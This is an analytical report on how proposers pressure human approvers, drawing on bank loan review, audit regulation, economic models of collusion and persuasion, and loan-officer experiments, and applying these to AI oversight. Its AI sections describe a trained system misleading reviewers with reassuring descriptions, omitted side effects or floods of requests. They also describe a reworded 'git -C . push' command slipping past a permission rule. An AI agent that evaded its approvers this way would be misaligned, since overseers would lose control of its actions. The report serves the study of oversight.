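# Pressure on human approvers when others profit from approval, and what it means for AI oversight

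## One party proposes and profits, another approves

In many organisations, one party gains when an action goes ahead, but someone else must approve it first. A company that wants a clean opinion on its accounts has to get it from an auditor, and a sales desk that wants to take on a new client needs a compliance officer to agree. Organisations split the work this way because the person who gains from an action is a poor judge of whether it should happen. Developers of AI systems now rely on the same split, with the system proposing an action and a person approving or refusing it.

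At one large European bank, loan officers proposed mortgages and risk managers decided on the riskier ones. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied some 76,000 applications that the bank handled between 2008 and 2011. A loan officer met the applicants and entered their income, existing debts, the value of the house and the size of the loan into the bank's system, which turned these details into a rating. The bank rewarded loan officers for the volume they lent. The riskier applications went on to a risk manager. The risk managers all worked in one city, never spoke to a borrower and drew a fixed salary. They read the file, asked the loan officer questions by email or telephone, and made the final decision, usually within a day or two.

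In one of these cases, the applicants wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed renovation. The application included no money for the work, and their income could not have covered it. The loan officer had a reason to overlook this, but the risk manager had a reason to notice it and turned the loan down.

The loan officer here is the proposer, the person, firm or AI system that wants an action approved and gains if it goes through. The risk manager is the approver, who must consent before the action can go ahead. The rule that such a loan may not be made until the risk manager agrees is an approval gate. Berg estimates that this gate cut defaults by more than half.

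Most applications at the bank never met a gate. The bank labelled 89 percent of them "green", and loan officers could grant those alone. That is self-approval: the person who profits also decides. Advice without a veto is different again. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), guidance from the international body of bank supervisors, asks risk managers to give their view of the risks when a bank plans a new product. If the business side can listen politely and launch anyway, there is no gate, however good the advice. (There is also less point in leaning on an adviser whom one is free to ignore. The veto is what makes an approver worth pressing.)

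Approvers have incentives too. At Berg's bank, risk management rather than the loan officers took the blame when too many loans went bad, so a risk manager who thought only of his own position would have refused nearly every application. An implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications counteracted this incentive, and the risk managers accepted about 80 percent.

### How a gate fails

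A gate can exist on paper and still let bad proposals through. The main routes are these:

- Selective or false information. A loan officer leaves the cost of a new roof out of the file.
- Threats and rewards. A finance director tells the auditors that they will lose their consulting contract if they object to the accounts.
- Choosing the approver. A company drops an auditor who objects and hires one who will not, a practice known as opinion shopping.
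- Bypass, which means getting the action done without the approver's decision. A loan officer alters the figures until the software colours the application green.
- Capture, a lasting state in which the approver serves the proposer's interest. A risk manager who hopes for a job in sales passes whatever sales sends him, year after year, and nobody has to ask.
- Exhausting the approver with volume. A programmer gets the hundredth request of the day from a coding system and no longer reads them.

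Several of these happen often enough for researchers to measure. Berg could see in the bank's records where a loan officer had entered details that called for a risk manager and then changed them to avoid one. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied a bank that decided applications on hard information alone (recorded, checkable facts, as opposed to soft information such as a view of the borrower's character). They found loan officers repeatedly trying to get an application over the cut-off. At both banks, the cut-off gave loan officers a reason to tamper with the inputs.

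The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law of 2002, made it illegal for a company's officers and directors to coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence its auditor. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule under that law, *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003), came with examples: bribes, offers of a future job or other contracts, a misleading legal analysis, threats to cancel the audit, trying to have a partner removed from the audit for objecting, blackmail, and physical threats. The rule also covers failed attempts to influence the auditor.

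Much of this can be ordinary business. The SEC accepted that companies replace auditors and award contracts for good reasons. Doing so becomes improper when an officer uses it to get the auditor's agreement and knows, or should know, that seriously misleading accounts could result. The SEC also did not want to punish people for arguing hard about accounting. That exemption matters to the definition of pressure, which in this report means any effort by the proposer's side to change the approver's decision by threat, reward, persistence or persuasion rather than by improving the proposal. A loan officer who comes back with a builder's estimate and a larger deposit has improved the proposal, while one who comes back a fourth time with the same file and a reminder of the branch's targets is applying pressure.

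### Pressure and inattention

People can also approve the wrong thing when nobody is pressuring them. An approver who is tired or bored, or who has just seen ninety harmless cases in a row, may say yes to the next one without looking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", where people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

From outside, a mistaken approval given under pressure looks like any other mistaken approval. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the same file reaching the same approver from someone with nothing to gain and no power over her. If she would refuse it, pressure influenced her decision. If she would still approve it, either she wasn't checking or the file would have fooled a careful reader.

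Pressure and inattention need different remedies. To reduce pressure, an organisation can change who hires, pays and dismisses the approver, and give her somebody to turn to when the proposer pressures her. These changes do little to make her read a long queue of requests more carefully. To reduce inattention, the organisation can send her fewer cases, sort them better, show the risky part of each more clearly, and have a second person repeat a sample of her decisions to see whether they were right (a back-check). But a lighter caseload does little for a risk manager whose bonus depends on the sales department. Even an approver who is alert and secure can approve a bad loan if the payslips are forged, so she also needs a source of facts that the proposer does not control.

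The volume of material can put pressure on an approver whether or not the proposer intends it. A proposer may overload the approver on purpose, and the SEC agreed that undue time pressure on auditors, or holding information back until late, can count as improper influence. A company may also deliver its papers late because its accounts department is disorganized. The auditor is equally short of time in both cases, but better planning would fix only the accidental delay, since a proposer who wants to rush the auditor would find another way.

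Approval rates are weak evidence of whether approvers are reviewing requests properly. Users of Claude Code, a programming system, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suspects that many of them click by reflex, but it also grants that most of the requests are probably safe, in which case a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. Berg's comparison with the making of saints also suggests that effective review can produce few rejections. The Catholic Church used to appoint a "devil's advocate" to argue against each candidate, and in Berg's telling the office rarely led to a rejection because its presence was enough to make the candidate's supporters behave properly. Since a high approval rate can result from either good or poor review, somebody has to check what was approved to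 tell which it was.

### Who approves what in a bank and in a listed company

Bank supervisors describe a bank's controls as "three lines of defence". The business units are the first line. They sell loans, make trades, and answer for the risks they take on. The risk management and compliance departments form the second line. Risk managers measure and challenge what the business units do, and may have the power to veto it; compliance officers watch for breaches of the law and the bank's own rules. Internal auditors, the third line, check afterwards whether the other two lines did their work. They do not normally approve loans or trades, and the Basel Committee wants them to have no part in designing or running the controls they inspect.

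This arrangement is based on segregation of duties, the principle that no one person should control all the critical stages of a process. For instance, the person who approves a payment should not also send the money.

Several of the Basel Committee's recommendations seem to address the routes listed above. Banks should set the pay of risk, compliance and audit staff independently of the business lines they oversee, so that the proposer can't use pay as a reward. Only the board or its risk committee should approve the appointment or dismissal of the chief risk officer. If the officer leaves, the bank should announce it publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. A risk manager who has moved from a business unit should not oversee activities they used to run. These recommendations are guidance on good practice and include no test of whether they work.

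A footnote in the same guidance discusses chief risk officers who sit on the committee that approves large loans. If one of those loans later looks doubtful, the officer has to criticise a decision he helped to make. Some banks therefore give the officer only a veto, so he can stop a loan but takes no part in granting it. An approver who shares responsibility for a decision has a reason to defend it, even if the proposer does nothing to influence him.

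In a listed company, the proposer is management, which prepares the financial statements and wants investors to believe them. The approver is the external auditor, an outside accounting firm. Under *AS 3101*, a standard from the US audit regulator (the PCAOB), the auditor can give an unqualified (or "clean") opinion only after auditing the statements to the PCAOB's standards and reaching a favourable conclusion on them as a whole.

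The weak point is that the company pays the auditor. US regulations keep this arrangement but change who chooses the auditor. *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rulebook, makes an audit committee of the board responsible for appointing, paying, retaining and overseeing the auditor, and for settling any dispute between the auditor and management over financial reporting. Every committee member must be a director, and none may accept consulting or advisory fees from the company or be otherwise affiliated with it. The company must provide whatever funding the committee judges appropriate.

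### Proposers and approvers in AI

An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A plain chatbot, by contrast, only produces text.

Developers shape such systems partly by reinforcement learning. The system produces some behaviour, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes behaviour with a high reward more likely. This cycle repeats many times. In training on human feedback, the reward comes from the judgements of people who compare or grade the system's outputs. Developers commonly fit a second model to those judgements so that it can score far more outputs than people could read. An approver who says "yes" is then helping to shape the system as well as deciding on one piece of its work.

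A permission prompt is an approval gate on a single action. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the agent is about to run the command "npm test". The screen shows the command, a short description ("Run the test suite") and a question about whether to proceed. The user can say no, say yes, say yes and skip the question for commands of that kind in future, or say yes and switch to "auto mode", in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) reviews the agent's actions in her place. The last two options also remove some of her later decisions.

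The software around the model enforces her answers, so the model cannot lift a restriction by writing that it has permission. But a reworded command can still bypass a rule. For example, a rule that refuses commands beginning "git push", which send code to a shared server, does not catch the same operation written as "git -C . push". An agent that tries a second wording after a refusal may get through, whether or not it has anything like an intention to evade the rule.

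Two parties can be the proposer in AI oversight. One is the system trained on approval. It earns no salary, and after training a single "yes" doesn't affect it unless the developer uses the record for further training. But during training, approval raised its reward, and the algorithm strengthened whatever behaviour had earned approval, including any that earned it by looking good to a hurried rater. Only in this respect is training roughly like the loan officer's commission.

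The other proposer is the person or firm that profits from the system's work. Each approval prompt interrupts that work and reduces output. Anthropic reports that, among business customers that have adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25 percent more pull requests (packages of code changes proposed for a project). Busier programmers may have been the ones who switched, so the figure does not prove that fewer interruptions caused the difference. A manager who reads it will still conclude that each interruption reduces output.

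The programmer who answers an agent's permission prompt is usually the person who set the task and wants it finished. She is a separate party from the agent, but she still gains from approving its actions. This makes her more like the bank's loan officer with a green application than its risk manager on a fixed salary.

The system and the firm also have different ways to influence reviewers. A trained system usually cannot fire its reviewer or offer her a job, but it can describe an action in reassuring words, leave out a side effect, or send forty requests in an hour. The firm picks the reviewers, sets their workload and pay, and decides whether the system has to ask for approval at all. These are powers that a bank's sales side would want over the people who approve its deals.

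## What economic theory predicts about pressure on approvers

Economists have modelled proposers and approvers since the 1970s, usually with regulators, managers or judges in mind. Their models differ mainly in why an approver would give in. In some, somebody pays her, while in others she knows less than the proposer or sees only evidence he has chosen. In nearly all of them, the proposer weighs what approval is worth to him against what it takes to get it.

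### The proposer's calculation

Say that a proposer gains an amount B if the approver agrees and nothing if she refuses. He can apply some amount of pressure, e, which might be hours of phone calls. Pressure raises the chance of approval, p(e), and costs him c(e) in time, favours and the risk of a complaint. His expected gain is

B·p(e) − c(e)

and he does best by adding pressure until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs:

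B·p′(e) = c′(e)

Here p′(e) is the extra chance of approval that a little more pressure buys, and c′(e) is its extra cost.

For example, suppose the chance of approval starts at 50 percent, each unit of pressure adds 10 percentage points, and e units cost e²/2 thousand dollars. A loan officer who would earn $10,000 from an approval applies one unit of pressure, which raises the chance to 60 percent. If he would earn $30,000, he applies three units and raises it to 80 percent.

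If the $30,000 officer faces an approver who barely responds, so that a unit of pressure adds only 1 point, he applies 0.3 units and his chance rises to 50.3 percent. If the approver responds as before but pressure costs ten times as much, the officer again applies 0.3 units, and his chance rises to 53 percent. The approver's veto, which is the same in all these cases, gives the proposer a reason to care what she decides, but he presses hard only if pressure works and is cheap enough. If even a little pressure costs more than it brings in, he applies none.

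The link between B and pressure does not depend on these numbers. Differentiating the condition gives

de/dB = p′(e) / (c″(e) − B·p″(e))

The denominator is positive at any ordinary maximum, so a larger gain means more pressure as long as p′(e) is above zero. (B is the proposer's own gain from a yes, which can be tiny in a huge deal if he earns a flat salary.)

The proposer could also use the hours he puts into pressure to improve the proposal or to get around the approver. Discouraging pressure may therefore lead one loan officer to get a builder's estimate and another to alter the applicant's stated income. The simple model also takes p(e) as given, without explaining why an approver would respond to pressure at all.

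### Paying the approver to resist

The most obvious explanation for why an approver gives in is that the proposer rewards her for it. Jean Tirole's 1986 paper on hierarchies and bureaucracies describes an organisation with three levels: a principal who bears the results, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who reports on the agent. The supervisor and the agent can make a secret deal that harms the principal.

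*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, working paper 1988, published as an article in 1991) applied this idea to regulation. Congress is the principal, a regulatory agency is the supervisor, and a monopoly firm is the agent. The firm's technology is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which. An efficient firm can profit by passing as an inefficient one, because Congress then pays it as if its work were harder than it is. The agency investigates and finds either proof of the firm's technology or nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof and report that it found nothing.

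When the agency holds proof that the firm is efficient, the firm will pay to keep it hidden. Such payments lose value on the way. Cash exposes both sides to prosecution, and an official would usually rather have money than an expensive dinner that cost the same. Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm has to spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency a benefit worth one dollar. If the firm's stake in concealment is S, the most it can offer is worth S/(1 + λ) to the agency. Congress can therefore prevent the deal by paying at least that much extra for the proof:

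reward ≥ S/(1 + λ)

If the stake is 100 and λ is 1.5, each dollar the firm spends delivers a benefit worth 40 cents, so the reward must be at least 40. If the reward were 30, the firm could offer a benefit worth 31 at a cost of 77.5 and still gain 22.5. Matching a reward of 40 would cost the firm the whole stake.

The reward has to depend on what the approver reports, so a generous flat salary doesn't work, because she would receive it whether she handed over the proof or hid it. By this reasoning, fixed salaries alone could not have kept the risk managers at Berg's bank honest, though their fear of blame for bad loans may have helped.

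Rewards of this kind need not be expensive. In Tirole's original version, the supervisor agrees to her contract before she knows what she will find. If she finds proof in one case out of five and receives 40 each time, the rewards average 8 per case, and the principal can lower her basic pay by that amount. She will accept this if she is indifferent to risk, but if she dislikes having her income depend on luck, she will want extra pay, and preventing collusion will cost the principal money.

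The principal can also reduce the stake. Laffont and Tirole find that Congress should give an inefficient firm weaker incentives to cut its costs than it would if nobody could influence the agency. An efficient firm then gains less by posing as an inefficient one, so Congress can offer the agency a smaller reward. However, the weaker incentives also make the industry less efficient. Similarly, a bank that paid its loan officers less per loan would reduce the pressure on its risk managers, but the loan officers would probably put in less effort.

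In the solution to this model, no one pays bribes because Congress has made them not worth paying. Tirole compared this to an iceberg, where the visible deals are the tip and the rules and pay schemes that organisations adopt to prevent deals are the hidden bulk. Seeing few bribery cases is therefore poor evidence that bribery was never a threat.

Laffont and Tirole think bribes are uncommon and hopes of a later job in the industry are more pervasive. Friendships also matter, and a firm can spare an agency trouble by not criticising it in public. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who warned that an officer who was too tough on contractors might damage his chances of a second career. The prospect of a job can influence such an officer without anyone offering him one, if he notices who gets hired.

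A proposer can also pay an approver not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added this possibility to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. The supervisor takes the money up front and never investigates, so she has no proof to hide. They found that the principal can sometimes ignore such deals when supervision is likely to turn up information cheaply. The deals are more of a problem when checking is slow and expensive.

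All of this relies on hard information, meaning proof that the supervisor cannot invent, so the principal can safely pay for it. If a bank paid its risk managers 40 for each refusal based on their own judgement of a borrower's character, they would refuse good borrowers too.

### Influence that wastes time

An approver who can't be bribed may still face a great deal of pressure. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design*, started from the fact that employers keep making decisions that affect employees after hiring them, such as who moves to the new office or gets the better territory. Employment contracts usually don't compensate the losers, and changing jobs is costly, so employees care a good deal about these decisions. If a manager has discretion over them, employees will spend working time trying to influence her.

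Milgrom called these efforts influence activities. They take working time from the organisation even if the manager sees through all of them. He proposed limiting the manager's discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to employees but very little to the organisation as a whole.

Suppose ten people want the same posting, and choosing the best candidate instead of the most senior would be worth $3,000 to the firm. If the manager is free to choose, each of the ten spends $1,000 worth of working time making a case to her. The firm loses $10,000 to gain $3,000, so it would do better to promote by seniority and refuse to discuss it. In the simple model, a fixed rule makes p′(e) zero for persuasion. If choosing the best candidate were instead worth $50,000, the firm should let the manager choose despite the lobbying.

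Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity*, generalised the point to any central authority, public or private. When someone has the power to intervene, others try to get her to use it, and she intervenes too often. Organisations should weigh these costs against the benefits of having a central decision-maker.

A rule removes the approver's discretion over the decision, but somebody still has to supply the facts it applies to. At the banks that Berg and his colleagues studied, the cut-offs were fixed and loan officers changed the inputs. Milgrom's remedy is therefore much better suited to facts that are hard to alter, such as an employee's date of hire, than to facts the proposer types in.

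The people with a stake in a decision are often the only ones who know much about it, so an approver who refuses to listen to them avoids their lobbying but also loses their information.

### A veto without knowledge

An approver may also give way because she doesn't know enough to choose for herself. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate face a set of possible projects, some of them disastrous. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it, because choosing blindly would be worse and doing nothing would gain her nothing.

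Suppose the superior is informed in 20 percent of cases and the subordinate in 90 percent, independently of each other. She chooses the project in the 20 percent of cases where she is informed. In another 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9), only the subordinate is informed, and she approves whatever he proposes. In the remaining 8 percent, neither is informed and no project goes ahead. The subordinate therefore decides most cases without pressuring her or lying to her, even though she has the right to decide all of them.

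How much she bothers to find out depends on how far she trusts him. Let V be what the right project is worth to her, q the chance that he is informed, and a the chance that his favourite is also hers. Her gain from becoming informed is then

V·(1 − a·q)

With q at 0.9 and a at 0.5, that comes to 0.55V. If a rises to 0.9, it drops to 0.19V. The more reliable the subordinate has been, the less sense it makes to check him, but an approver who reasons this way is exposed if the subordinate's interests later change.

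An owner's checking also discourages her subordinate from investigating projects. The more often she overrules him, the less he gains from investigating, so he learns less about the projects. An owner who wants initiative from subordinates may therefore deliberately stay too busy to examine everything.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* lists several conditions that raise a subordinate's real authority: overload, lenient rules, urgent decisions, reputation, the way the organisation measures performance, and having several superiors. A proposer can create overload and urgency himself. Both can give him influence even over an approver he could never bribe, because they make it harder for her to become informed.

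If an approver can't tell good proposals from bad, and a bad approval hurts her as much as a good one helps her, she should approve every proposal when more than half are good and refuse every one when fewer are. If only 30 percent are good, she refuses everything. The proposer then wants her to have information, though he would like to choose what kind.

### When the proposer designs the test

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how much a proposer can gain by choosing what an approver learns. Their proposer is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth. The approver is a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both believe at the start that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge counts either kind of error as equally bad, so she convicts if she is at least 50 percent sure. (When she is exactly 50 percent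 sure she is indifferent, and the model has her side with the prosecutor.)

Suppose 30 of 100 proposals are good and 70 are bad, and the approver approves a proposal only if it has at least a 50 percent chance of being good. If she learns nothing about them, she approves none. If a perfect test shows her which are good, she approves 30. The proposer can get more approvals with a test that passes all 30 good proposals and 30 of the bad ones. A proposal that passes then has a 50 percent chance of being good, so she approves all 60 that pass.

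| Result of the test | Good proposals | Bad proposals | Chance that a proposal is good | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 30 | 50% | Approve |
| Fail | 0 | 40 | 0% | Refuse |

No test could get more than 60 proposals approved, because at least half of those she approves must be good and only 30 are good. In general, if a share μ of proposals are good and she needs confidence t that a proposal is good before approving it, where t is greater than μ, the proposer can get at most a share μ/t of proposals approved.

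This approver knows exactly how the test works, reasons correctly from each result, and has not been deceived. Yet the test benefits only the party that designed it. With the test, she decides 70 cases correctly, the 30 good ones and the 40 that failed, which is the same number she would have gotten right by refusing every case.

The result depends on a strong assumption, which economists call commitment. The proposer must choose the test before he knows how it will come out, and he must show the approver both the design and the true result. He can't run it ten times and show her only the best run. He benefits from these restrictions, because if he could always rewrite the result, he would report a pass every time. She would know this, ignore the report and refuse all 100.

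Reality often lies between these extremes, and *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers that middle ground. In one of its examples, a country's leader wants a firm to invest, and the firm relies on a central bank report whose content the leader sometimes dictates. In the example of the 100 proposals, suppose the proposer can secretly change the result to a pass in some share of cases. If that share is at most 3/7, or about 43 percent, he can compensate by designing a stricter test and still get 60 approvals. Above 3/7, a pass no longer leaves the approver 50 percent sure, even if the test is perfect, and approvals drop from 60 to none. More influence over the assessor can therefore leave the proposer worse off, provided the approver knows how much influence the proposer has.

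That condition is hard to meet. A real approver may not know that the company picked the one laboratory likely to pass its product, or what share of proposals are good. Opinion shopping relies on this sort of ignorance. An approver who overestimates the test's reliability or the share of good proposals will approve things she should have refused.

A stricter standard would help her. If she insisted on 90 percent confidence, the proposer's best test would pass the 30 good proposals and only 3.3 bad ones on average, and she would be right in about 97 cases out of 100. But she would be tempted to relent, because she does better by approving a proposal that is 60 percent likely to be good than by refusing it. A proposer who expects her to give in will design his test so that a pass means only a 50 percent chance that the proposal is good. To hold to 90 percent, she needs a binding rule or a job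 in which she suffers more for a bad approval than for a wrong refusal.

### How far capture goes

The models so far concern single decisions or contracts. George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" offered an explanation of why a whole agency might serve the industry it regulates. According to ProMarket (2022), the idea came out of earlier work on electricity, in which Stigler and Claire Friedland looked for evidence that regulation lowered prices for consumers and found none.

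Stigler concluded that an industry acquires regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He argued that businesses often want regulation, since a licence requirement can keep out their competitors. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though scholars now rarely discuss one without the other. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Stigler’s Economic Theory of Regulation* (2021) credits the article with turning scholars away from the view that regulation arises almost naturally wherever markets fail.

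The argument depends on who finds it worthwhile to organise. A rule might give five firms $10 million each and cost ten million households $6 each. The households lose $60 million in total, more than the firms gain. But a firm will hire lawyers to gain $10 million, and hardly anyone will read a draft regulation to save $6. In the simple model, B is large for each firm and very small for each household.

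Consumer groups won some of these contests in the 1970s, which did not fit well with the idea that industry always wins. Sam Peltzman's 1976 version of the theory allowed officials to arbitrate between competing interests. Laffont and Tirole departed further from the idea that regulation goes to the highest bidder, because in their model an interest group's power also depends on what it wants. An agency can hide information but can't manufacture it, so a group has power over the agency only if it gains from Congress being uninformed. They also found that a group's power can hurt it, because Congress anticipates the influence and changes the contract to leave the group with less.

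Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars diagnose capture too easily. A rule that favours an industry may be a mistake, or may even be good policy. Showing capture requires evidence that the industry acted to shift the rule away from the public interest. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence makes regulation worse but still leaves it useful. The same distinction applies to other approvers. A risk manager who hopes for a job in sales may approve doubtful loans but still stop fraudulent ones. A bank that abolished her post because she was biased would then lose that protection.

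### When opposed interests help

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that people with a stake in the outcome can produce better decisions, provided they want opposite things. This contrasts with the models above, which might suggest that the best approver is a neutral one whom nobody with a stake can reach.

Suppose a company can expand product A, expand product B, or change nothing. There may be good evidence for A, for B, or for both. If evidence for both turns up, it cancels out and the company changes nothing. The owner can't see how hard anyone searches for evidence, so she can base pay only on the resulting decision.

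Suppose searching for evidence on either side of a decision costs 1 and succeeds 40 percent of the time. A single neutral investigator receives a bonus whenever the company changes course. If he searches one side, he has a 40 percent chance of the bonus. If he searches both, he gets it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The second search raises his chance by only 8 percentage points, because evidence on one side cancels evidence on the other. He will do the second search only if the bonus is at least 12.5, so the owner pays an average of at least 6 for two searches that cost 2.

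The owner could instead hire two advocates and pay each one only when the decision goes his way. Each wins 24 percent of the time if he searches (0.4 × 0.6) and never if he doesn't. A bonus of about 4.2 is enough to make searching worthwhile, and the owner pays 2 on average for the same two searches. Another problem with the neutral investigator is that when he finds evidence on both sides, he can collect his bonus by hiding the evidence for one side. An advocate would also like to hide evidence that hurts his cause, but his opponent is searching for it.

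A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, considers a decision-maker who can pay for the information itself as well as by the outcome. It concludes that people who already care which side wins cost less to hire than impartial ones.

On this view, a loan officer who argues for a loan and a risk manager who looks for reasons to refuse it can together find out more than two neutral clerks. The model fits Berg's bank only loosely, because the risk manager there both argued against the loan and decided on it, while in the model somebody else decides. The model also assumes that both sides have the means to search for evidence. If the loan officer controls the file and the risk manager has ten minutes, the risk manager can't search well enough to provide real opposition.

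Opposition also fails when both sides want the decision-maker to stay ignorant. Laffont and Tirole give the example of a factory that pollutes its neighbourhood. The firm wants Congress not to learn about its technology, so that it can keep its extra profit. Environmentalists want the same, because an uninformed Congress orders less production and therefore less pollution. Although their aims conflict, each group would sometimes pay the agency to withhold what it knows. In this model, better organised environmentalists even raise the firm's profit, as long as Congress cannot shut the factory down.

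A companion paper with almost the same title, *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), looks at public hearings, where watchdog groups can challenge a rule proposed by a regulator who may have sided with industry. How much a hearing achieves depends on the watchdogs, who help only if they can find out what the regulator left out and want it known.

### What the evidence can test

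These models make predictions that bank records, experiments and surveys can check, at least in part:

- Raising the proposer's gain from approval should produce more pressure and more tampering, even if the approver and her rules stay the same.
- Cutting the proposer's power over the approver's pay or career should reduce bad approvals, even if he still has just as much to gain.
- Where a fixed cut-off replaces judgement, proposers should argue less and adjust the inputs more. Cases should then pile up just on the right side of the line.
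- Overloaded or hurried approvers should accept more of what proposers recommend, and so should approvers with long experience of a reliable proposer.
- If proposers choose the test or the assessor, many of the approved cases should barely meet the approver's standard.
- Approvers who gain by finding problems, or suffer by missing them, should find more than approvers whose pay and reputation are the same either way.

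Some of these results would fit more than one theory. If approvals rise when proposers earn more per deal, the proposers may be pressing approvers harder, or they may be working harder and bringing in better proposals. To tell which, a researcher has to look at how the approved cases turned out. A higher default rate among approved loans would point to pressure, and a lower one to better proposals.

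Milgrom's theory and the theory of advocates predict different results when an organisation stops proposers and approvers from arguing. Stopping the argument should save time and leave decisions about as good as before if most of it is an influence activity, but should make decisions worse if the two sides are uncovering facts that neither would have looked for alone. Berg's records of loans that needed a risk manager's approval can be used to test the advocates theory, because the same bank also made loans that didn't need approval.

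## Experiments that change how proposers and approvers are paid

Banks that pay staff per loan may also hire people who lend readily, so comparing them with banks that pay a salary can't isolate the effect of pay. An experiment can, by changing one group's pay and keeping a similar group's pay the same. Economists have studied such changes among bank staff in India and the United States and among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

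### Paying the approver to say yes

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) recruited about 200 loan officers from Indian commercial banks and paid them to judge real loan applications. The median officer was 35 and had ten years' experience. A large lender supplied 676 files on small-business loans of roughly $3,000 to $10,000, along with repayment records showing which borrowers had defaulted.

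For loans of this kind, sales agents collect the information and a loan officer decides from the file without meeting the applicant. The participants were therefore approvers, much like the risk managers at Berg's bank, even though they were called loan officers. The experiment changed what they earned for approving a loan.

In each session an officer judged six files. Borrowers had repaid four of the loans and defaulted on one, and the lender had turned down the sixth application. The officers didn't know this mix. The researchers assigned a pay scheme at random for each officer and session, and collected more than 14,000 decisions over about a year. These were the three main schemes:

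| Pay scheme | Approve, borrower repays | Approve, borrower defaults | Refuse | Approving pays if the chance of repayment is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Rs 20 | 0 | Rs 10 | 50% |
| Penalty for defaults | Rs 50 | −Rs 100 | 0 | 67% |
| Volume | Rs 20 | Rs 20 | 0 | 0% |

The last column is calculated from the payments. Under the penalty scheme, approving a loan with a chance q of repayment earns the officer 50q − 100(1 − q) rupees on average, which is positive only if q is above two-thirds. Under the volume scheme, approving always earns Rs 20, so an officer who cared only about money would approve all six files without opening them.

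Officers on volume pay approved 84 percent of applications, compared with 72 percent under the baseline. Cole and colleagues put the increase at about 8 percentage points after adjusting for differences between officers and files. Officers on volume pay also caught fewer bad loans, refusing 19 percent of those that had gone on to default, compared with 28 percent under the baseline and 39 percent under the penalty scheme.

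The officers' overall accuracy hardly changed, at 65 percent on volume pay and 64 percent under the baseline. Most of the files were good, so when officers approved more of them, the extra correct decisions offset the extra mistakes. An officer who approved everything would have been right about two-thirds of the time. A bank that judged its approvers by their share of correct decisions would have seen no problem, even though a default usually costs a lender more than a good loan earns.

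The evidence that volume pay hurt the lender is weaker than it appears from the approval figures. The rise in approvals of loans that defaulted was significant at the 10 percent level in one analysis and not significant in another. Across all sessions, volume pay made no significant difference to profit per approved loan. In the sessions where officers had to pay Rs 3 to open most sections of a file, profit per approved loan was significantly lower than under the baseline, by $166 on loans with a median size of about $6,400.

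Officers on volume pay still refused one application in six, and they read about as much of each file as officers on the baseline scheme, though reading earned them nothing. Cole and colleagues think this was because they cared about their reputations and careers. Younger officers read more than older ones, as did officers from private banks, where good work is more likely to lead to promotion. But the officers from private banks also cut their spending on information the most when they moved to volume pay.

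The penalty scheme had the opposite effect. Officers read about 0.4 more sections of each file, on top of an average of about five, and the lender earned $149 to $176 more on each loan they approved. But when the researchers paid the money three months late, officers no longer bought extra information. This is a problem for paying approvers by results, since bad loans and false accounts usually take much longer than three months to come to light. Late payment may also have made volume pay less harmful, as the loss per approved loan dropped from $166 to $55, but that difference could be due to chance.

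### Whether approvers come to believe their own ratings

Before deciding on a loan, each officer rated the applicant from 0 to 100 on 15 criteria, with higher scores for better credit. The ratings didn't affect anyone's pay, and the researchers reminded the officers that the staff running the sessions would never review the ratings. So an officer who wanted the volume bonus could give an applicant a terrible rating and approve the loan anyway.

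Officers on volume pay nevertheless gave ratings that were 0.145 standard deviations higher, or about two points out of 100, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. When Cole and colleagues adjusted for which officer was rating which file, the difference shrank to 0.006 standard deviations, or practically zero. The adjusted estimate is also more precise, so the evidence that volume pay inflated ratings is weak.

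The paper's introduction gives a much larger figure, up to 0.3 standard deviations, and attributes it to volume pay. But in a 2012 draft, Cole and colleagues reported that figure for officers who earned Rs 50 or Rs 100 if they approved a loan and the borrower repaid it, and nothing otherwise. This gave the officers a strong reason to approve loans. The draft's figure for plain volume pay was at most 0.16.

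If the small rise in ratings was real, it could have several explanations. An officer may look less hard for trouble and so find fewer warning signs, in which case her high rating is honest but poorly informed. She may knowingly inflate the rating because she fears for her reputation if she approves a loan she has just rated badly. Or she may deceive herself, coming to believe that the loans are good because she dislikes the thought of approving bad ones for money. The 2012 draft presented the ratings as direct evidence that pay distorts beliefs, but in the later version Cole and colleagues accepted that they couldn't tell these explanations apart.

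They do point to laboratory experiments in which people deceived themselves in a similar way. Participants who played buyers in an invented market put a lower value on what was for sale than those who played sellers, and also forecast lower prices.

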